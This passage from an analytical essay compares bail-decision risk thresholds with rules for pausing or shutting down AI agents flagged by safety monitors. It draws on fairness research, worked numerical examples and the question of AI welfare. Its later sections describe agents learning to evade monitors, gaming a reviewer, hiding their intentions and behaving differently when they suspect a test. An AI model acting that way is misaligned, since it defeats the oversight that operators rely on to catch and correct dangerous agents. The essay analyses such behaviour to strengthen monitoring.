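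The invented company could equalise its rates in two ways. It could lower the security testing rate to 4.8% by pausing only about 49 of the 400 high-scoring sessions. It would then fail to pause 17 or 18 more dangerous agents and lose about 1,230 units of benefit, using the earlier figures of 1 unit of harm from a pause and 90 units prevented when the agent is dangerous. Or it could raise the web development rate to 38.9% by pausing about 340 more sessions that scored only 0.5%. That would lose only about 190 units, so a company required to equalise the rates would have a reason to choose it, even though it would still pause just as many security testing sessions.

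Unequal false-positive rates are also poor evidence of unequal standards. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two groups with the same average risk. A single threshold gives them different false-positive rates because one group has more high-risk members.

### The case for equal false-positive rates

Equal error rates are appealing because the safe testers have done nothing to deserve more halts than the safe web developers. Calibration doesn't address that concern. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the difference between two groups in the average penalty for people who would not reoffend equals the difference in their false-positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If each pause lasts an hour, a safe security session loses 23 minutes on average and a safe web session loses 3.

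American discrimination law gives this view some support. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, describe a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone but excluded most Black employees and had little to do with how well people worked, so the Court found it illegal. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, even a useful requirement can be illegal if another would serve the same purpose with less disparity. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the ideal test for bail compares the release rates of Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. The doctrine protects groups such as races, not security testers, but an operator could still look for a less unequal rule that works as well.

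Calibration is also a weaker protection than it seems. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who detains anyone with at least a 30% risk of reoffending. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% reoffend. The official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The official therefore detains only Black defendants, even though every score is calibrated.

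A monitor could do something similar by accident. If its scores depended only on the kind of work, it would give every web session a score of 0.7% and every security session 2.3%. Those scores would also be calibrated, but the company would pause all 1,000 security sessions and none of the web sessions.

Biased labels are harder to detect. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a tool that predicts arrests can overstate Black defendants' risk of offending. An operator's labels come from reviewers, and if they condemn exploit code more readily than other code, a monitor trained on their verdicts will learn the same bias. Checking its scores against more of their verdicts won't reveal it. Mayson argues that adjusting algorithms to equalise their predictions is superficial at best, because all prediction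 relies on the past.

One threshold still seems the better rule for an operator. The strongest objections are to scores based on crude evidence or biased labels, and equalising the error rates would correct neither. A large gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate both the evidence and the labels.

### When security testers should get a different rule

Better evidence can narrow the gap without a separate threshold. Suppose the company asks security testers to show written permission from the owner of the system they are testing. Of the 400 high-scoring sessions, 300 have permission, and 3 of those (1%) are dangerous. Of the other 100, 17 are dangerous. The company can let the 300 continue because their 1% danger rate is below the same 1.1% threshold. Its false-positive rate for security testing falls from 38.9% to 8.5%. Its net gain rises slightly, from 1,400 to 1,430 units, because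 the benefit of sparing 297 safe sessions outweighs the harm of missing three more dangerous ones.

The monitor may also need to take into account the kind of work being done. Women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Likewise, an exploit may be less alarming in a security project than in a payroll system.

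Verifying a user's identity is useful only as far as it predicts harm. It may rule out many attackers, but a trusted tester's agent can still misjudge which machines it is allowed to touch or follow instructions planted in a file. The company should compare harm rates for verified and unverified users before relaxing its rule, and shouldn't assume verification reduces every kind of harm equally.

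A different threshold is justified when a halt does a different amount of harm. If a pause ruins a timed security test and does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5.6%, and sessions scored 5% should continue. Anyone else whose work suffers as much from a pause should get the same threshold. The company could instead choose a milder halt. If testers already work on copies of real systems, moving their agents to a sandbox might do only a quarter of a unit of harm each time, so 400 halts would do 100 units of harm instead of 400.

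Some harms don't appear in any single session. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that separate standards can make sense when wider effects outweigh the immediate ones, such as when a bank's lending changes how wealth is distributed over time. An operator could make a similar argument if false alarms drove security testers away and left flaws unrepaired, but would need evidence that this was happening.

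### Racial disparities in bail decisions

The same rule can affect two groups differently if the people applying it follow it more often for one group than the other. After Kentucky began recommending lenient bail below a cut-off score, Albright found that lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at similar rates. The gap between white and Black defendants after the change was 9.3 points. If judges had always followed the recommendation, differences in risk scores would have produced a gap of 3.3 points.

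Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, it shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, perhaps because they expected it to give them less political protection in racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants lost significance once the analysis accounted for whether the county was rural. An operator could have a similar problem if one team reviews security sessions and another reviews everything else, so it should compare how closely each team follows the threshold.

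Measuring wrongful detention by race is harder, because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. Because judges were assigned almost at random, Arnold and colleagues needed only the average risk of misconduct for each race. They estimated it by extending the trend among New York's lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

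Not all of those 4.2 points represent prejudice. A judge who estimated risk accurately and applied one threshold to everyone could also produce such a gap if the groups' average risks differed, for the same reason as in the security example. A further model provided evidence of both racial bias and judgments based on real differences in average risk.

Williams and Kolter tried to estimate judges' thresholds directly, because average outcomes can look the same whether a judge uses one threshold or two. They found that nearly all of the 50 Pennsylvania magistrates they studied were more willing to set cash bail for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same chance of missing court. This is closer to evidence of a double standard, but it depends on whether their model estimated that chance correctly.

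*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) studied 1,990 cases in one Virginia county, using records that contained no outcomes. It treated the risk tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two unreliable measurements of whether a defendant would miss court or reoffend, and used a statistical model to infer the errors in each. Among defendants who would have done neither, the model estimated that 39.7% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants were wrongly detained. These figures are much weaker evidence than the New York estimates because there were no outcomes to check the model against.

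Correcting for missing outcomes can make an algorithm both fairer and more accurate. In Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), algorithms that made this correction in New York bail data removed the disparity between defendants with the same potential outcomes and predicted misconduct better. An operator whose monitor was trained only on sessions that ran to the end may likewise be able to improve both fairness and accuracy before having to trade one for the other.

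### False flags on legitimate security work

AI developers acknowledge that their safety systems sometimes stop legitimate security work, but there is little public evidence of how often. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that its automated safeguards may occasionally flag security research or defensive work, and the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity. OpenAI expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that could still be a large share of security work. If security testing made up 1% of traffic and the safeguards flagged 40% of it, those flags would cover only 0.4% of all traffic.

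OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* shows one such flag. A user asks for an exploit for a published vulnerability to test a fix in an authorised environment. With default access, the system may flag the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, then suggest that the user rephrase the request or join a programme for authorised security work. Rephrasing adds little evidence that the user is legitimate, since an attacker can do it too. The identity verification offered in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* adds some, though users with trusted access must still follow the company's usage policies. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people misusing a model, so their error rates might not carry over to agents that overreach by mistake.

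Appeals may not give an accurate count of wrongful decisions. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, or roughly one reversal for every 850 bans.

Neither figure is an error rate. Most banned users didn't appeal. Some may have known they had broken the rules, and others may have given up. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company also bans accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported location, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that a safety monitor was wrong. Banning an account also differs from halting an agent, and we can't tell from totals for all users whether security testers fared worse than others.

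The appeal rate can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, or about one appeal for every 20 bans. In the second half, there was one for every 28. Bans then rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If many of the new bans were on automated accounts, the appeal rate could fall even if the company treated genuine users no better.

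An operator can roughly measure the gap in false-positive rates between groups without using appeals or outcomes. When dangerous sessions are rare, the share of a group's sessions that the operator halts is close to the group's false-positive rate. In the example, the company pauses 40% of all security sessions and 38.9% of the safe ones.

Checking whether the scores are calibrated in each group takes much more work, because each group would need its own 270 harmless releases to show that its flags fall below the 1.1% threshold. Ten kinds of work would need 2,700 releases, or 180 days at 15 a day. The company should start with the groups it halts most often, and randomly choose which halts to investigate within each group so that the results don't depend on who complains.

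## Where the comparison with bail fails

Some lawyers would reject the whole threshold calculation if it concerned a person. They believe the state may never jail a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime, however likely the crime is. Stevenson and Mayson, whose survey compared jail with crime, acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view, and cite the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. Mayson quotes Tribe's principle that nobody should go to prison because of an accusation "unless the government's need to prosecute him compels incarceration". That principle would presumably allow a court to hold someone who is about to flee, but not someone who is merely dangerous.

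The formula can't represent a right of this kind by treating detention as a very great harm, because a large enough harm from violence would still outweigh it. Tribe's principle rules out detention whether the chance of violence is 5% or 99%.

Anthony Salerno's lawyers argued something similar to the U.S. Supreme Court, calling the constitutional guarantee of due process a "wall" that no government interest could surmount. The majority answered that the government already holds some people without convicting them, such as enemy aliens in wartime and people whose mental illness makes them dangerous. Justice Marshall objected that the statute lets the government jail people for crimes it predicts they will commit, while they await trial on charges that are "legally presumed to be untrue".

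Not all opponents of preventive detention rely on the presumption of innocence. In *Preventive Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process*, Alschuler (1986) argued that no government interest justifies preventive detention without significant proof of past wrongdoing or of an inability to control one's behaviour, but he rejected the claim that such detention departs from the presumption of innocence.

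An AI agent has no such rights. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise such personhood, and lists AI alongside bodies of water and atmospheric gases.

The formula therefore suits agents better than defendants, because halting an agent doesn't override anyone's right to liberty. But this doesn't reduce the harm from the invented company's halts, because its figures of 1 unit of harm for a pause and 20 for a shutdown count only lost and half-finished work. A user can lose an afternoon to a mistaken halt whatever the agent's legal status. Written reasons and appeals are also still useful because they help reviewers find mistakes.

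### Whether a halt could harm the agent

Legal personhood and moral status are separate questions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that some AI systems will soon be welfare subjects, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years. The Review also says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

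If agents did have welfare, halting them could be wrong for their own sake. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier research identified confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as apparent harms to AI systems, although all four are standard oversight tools. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) argue that safety and welfare may therefore conflict. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes the resulting fear that attention to welfare will slow urgent safety work, and replies that welfare-like states, if they exist, would affect how models behave. Safety researchers would then have their own reason to study them.

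*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that moral consideration is compatible with interrupting and correcting AI systems. It recommends reversible changes and as little deletion as possible. It also warns that a strong refusal to be deleted doesn't prove that a system has welfare. Operators need that warning because an agent could otherwise make its own halt look more harmful by protesting.

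Any harm to the agent belongs in D, the loss from a halt, because the agent would suffer it whether or not it was dangerous. Suppose the company sees a 1% chance that its agents have welfare. If they do, a pause does 10 units of harm to the agent and permanent deletion does 2,000. The expected harm of a pause is then 0.1 units, which raises the pause threshold only from 1.1% to 1.2%. The expected harm of a shutdown that deletes the agent is 20 units, which doubles D and raises the threshold from 21% to 42.1%. A session that a reviewer has judged dangerous has a 41.9% chance of being dangerous, so it would no longer quite justify the shutdown.

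These figures are guesses, and nobody knows how to measure them well. Still, they suggest that concern for welfare is a much better argument against deleting agents than against pausing them. An operator can mostly avoid the problem by saving the agent before shutting it down.

### When one dangerous agent is evidence about the rest

One defendant's crime is hardly any evidence about the next defendant, so the weaker bail judges were wrong to release fewer people after hearing about someone else's violent crime. An operator could be right to react this way to an incident, because thousands of its agents may run on the same model. Quarantine, which Mayson lists among the forms of detention that don't depend on a crime, is a closer comparison, since one infected passenger is a reason to hold everyone else on the ship.

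Even agents sold under different names can share a fault. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. An operator who found that Fable tended to delete the wrong files should suspect that Mythos does too.

Suppose the invented company moves all its agents to a new model version. One new version in 100 has a fault that makes 10% of sessions dangerous instead of the usual 0.1%. On the first morning, reviewers read 20 finished sessions chosen at random and find that one was dangerous.

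A dangerous session is 100 times as likely if the version has the fault, and a safe session is about 0.9 times as likely. The odds of a fault were 1 to 99, so they become

1/99 × 100 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14, or a probability of about 12%

The chance that any other session is dangerous is then 12% × 10% + 88% × 0.1%, or about 1.3%, up from 0.2% before the reviewers started. The table also shows this chance after the monitor has judged a session, assuming that its recall is still 80% and its false-positive rate 2%.

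| Dangerous sessions found | Chance of a fault | Chance another session is dangerous | If the monitor flags it | If the monitor doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading any | 1% | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.04% |
| 0 of 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 0.02% |
| 1 of 20 | 12% | 1.3% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 2 of 20 | 94% | 9.4% | 81% | 2.1% |

After one dangerous session, a flag alone justifies a shutdown for the first time, but unflagged agents should keep running. After two dangerous sessions, even an unflagged agent has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous. That is above the 1.1% threshold for a pause, so the company has to consider halting the whole fleet.

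The harm from halts can also depend on how many happen at once. Among 1,000 unflagged agents, about 21 are dangerous. Pausing all 1,000 prevents roughly 1,870 units of harm and causes 1,000. But if stopping everyone's work at once does 2 units of harm per agent instead of 1, because nobody can take over a colleague's task, the pause causes 2,000 units of harm, slightly more than it prevents. The company should estimate the harm of a fleet-wide halt separately, before it needs one.

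The calculation works only because the reviewers chose the 20 sessions at random. On an ordinary day they confirm that about seven of the sessions flagged by the monitor are dangerous, so one more flagged session is no reason for alarm. The halt should also cover only the agents that share the cause. If an agent went wrong because of instructions planted in a file, the halt should cover the agents that have read the file, including any that run on a different model.

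Shared faults weaken the check on the threshold too. The company's trial of 300 released agents treated each release as separate evidence. If all 300 ran in weeks when no attacker had planted anything, the result is of little use for predicting what will happen in a week when one has.

The monitor may share the agent's fault. Codex's reviewer, for example, is also a Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues explain that separating the two roles helps because the reviewer isn't trying to finish the task. But two similar models could still misread the same ambiguous request, and the monitor would then miss the sessions in which the agent was most likely to go wrong. An operator could test for this by comparing the monitor's recall with that of a monitor built on another company's model.

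### Saving and resuming an agent

An operator can save an agent's state, stop it, read its log and restart it from the same point, but a jailed defendant cannot get the time back, even if a court later rules in their favour. The study of Philadelphia and Miami found that people whom judges had jailed were less likely to have a formal job years later.

Saving an agent before shutting it down lowers the harm of a wrongful halt, provided someone discovers that it was wrongful. The invented company assumed that a shutdown does 20 units of harm. If the company saved each agent first, so that a user could appeal and recover the work, that figure might fall to 5. The threshold for a shutdown would then drop from 21% to 5.3%. The net gain from reviewing flags would rise from 96 units a day to 354, because the 17 or so daily shutdowns would do 86 units of harm instead of 344.

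Saving preserves only the agent, though, while everything around it keeps changing. During the pause, a colleague may edit the same files, the agent's login may expire, or the customer may miss a deadline. An agent that resumes after three days could do new damage by acting on what was true when it stopped. It should check what has changed before continuing, and the operator should still limit how long a pause can last.

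### Harm that takes seconds

A person awaiting trial might commit a crime at any time over several months, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. This difference affects e, the share of the harm that a halt prevents.

If the harm builds up steadily over T minutes and the halt takes effect t minutes after it starts, then

e = 1 − t ÷ T, or zero if t is longer than T

A halt after half an hour prevents 75% of a leak that takes two hours, but none of a deletion that takes ten minutes. On the invented company's average flag, which has a 3.8% chance of being dangerous, a pause is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 26% of the harm. The pause therefore has to take effect within about seven minutes for the ten-minute deletion, and within about seven seconds for a ten-second one, before a person could open the log. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a halt that comes after the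 damage prevents none of it, even if the agent is certain to be dangerous.

The police have usually locked a defendant up before a judge considers bail. The judge may take 48 hours, which is hard on the defendant, but the public is safe during the wait. An agent keeps working while a reviewer reads its log, unless something has already stopped it. For fast harms, the operator should therefore let the monitor pause the agent automatically and have a person review the pause afterwards.

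When harm is both fast and irreversible, the monitor has to check the command before it runs. Codex's Auto-review does this for actions outside the sandbox and rarely interrupts the user. Checking beforehand adds some delay to every action the monitor reviews. An operator could accept that delay for deletions and uploads, and check reversible actions, such as edits to a draft, after they run.

### Agents that adapt to the monitor

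Most of the inputs to a bail score are fixed by the time of the arrest. A defendant can't change their age or erase a past conviction before the hearing. A monitor's flags depend on the agent's conduct, which can change. Developers may train an agent in ways that reward it for avoiding flags, and an agent may try another approach during a task after a refusal.

Operators often want an agent to try another method after a refusal, since the refusal is supposed to send it towards a safer one. But Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer, and it stops the agent after repeated refusals partly to make such attempts less likely. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

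When agents adapt, old estimates of recall become unreliable, but the number of flags may hardly change. Suppose the invented company's agents change so that the monitor catches only 40% of dangerous sessions instead of 80%. Correct flags fall from eight a day to four, and missed dangerous sessions rise from two to six. The company still gets 200 false alarms a day, so total flags fall only from 208 to 204, which nobody would notice. The chance that a flag is correct falls to 2%, too low to justify the harm of pausing and reviewing, although the agents are as dangerous as before. If the company looked only at its flags, it could conclude that its agents had become safer and relax the rule. It would have to keep reading randomly chosen sessions to discover the change.

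Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and recent models show more signs of this suspicion, so test results may misstate the risk in real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". The direction of the error is also uncertain. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, complains that the company's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

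Bail researchers study what defendants did after real decisions, but an operator that relies on tests has to consider that its agents may behave differently in real work. This affects every estimate that comes from a test, including the harm rate in a sandbox and the monitor's recall on planted cases. If 300 sandbox sessions produce no harm, the operator can put the sandbox rate below about 1%. If its agents are twice as likely to do harm in real work, the limit there is about 2%, which is high enough to justify the pauses that the test seemed to rule out.
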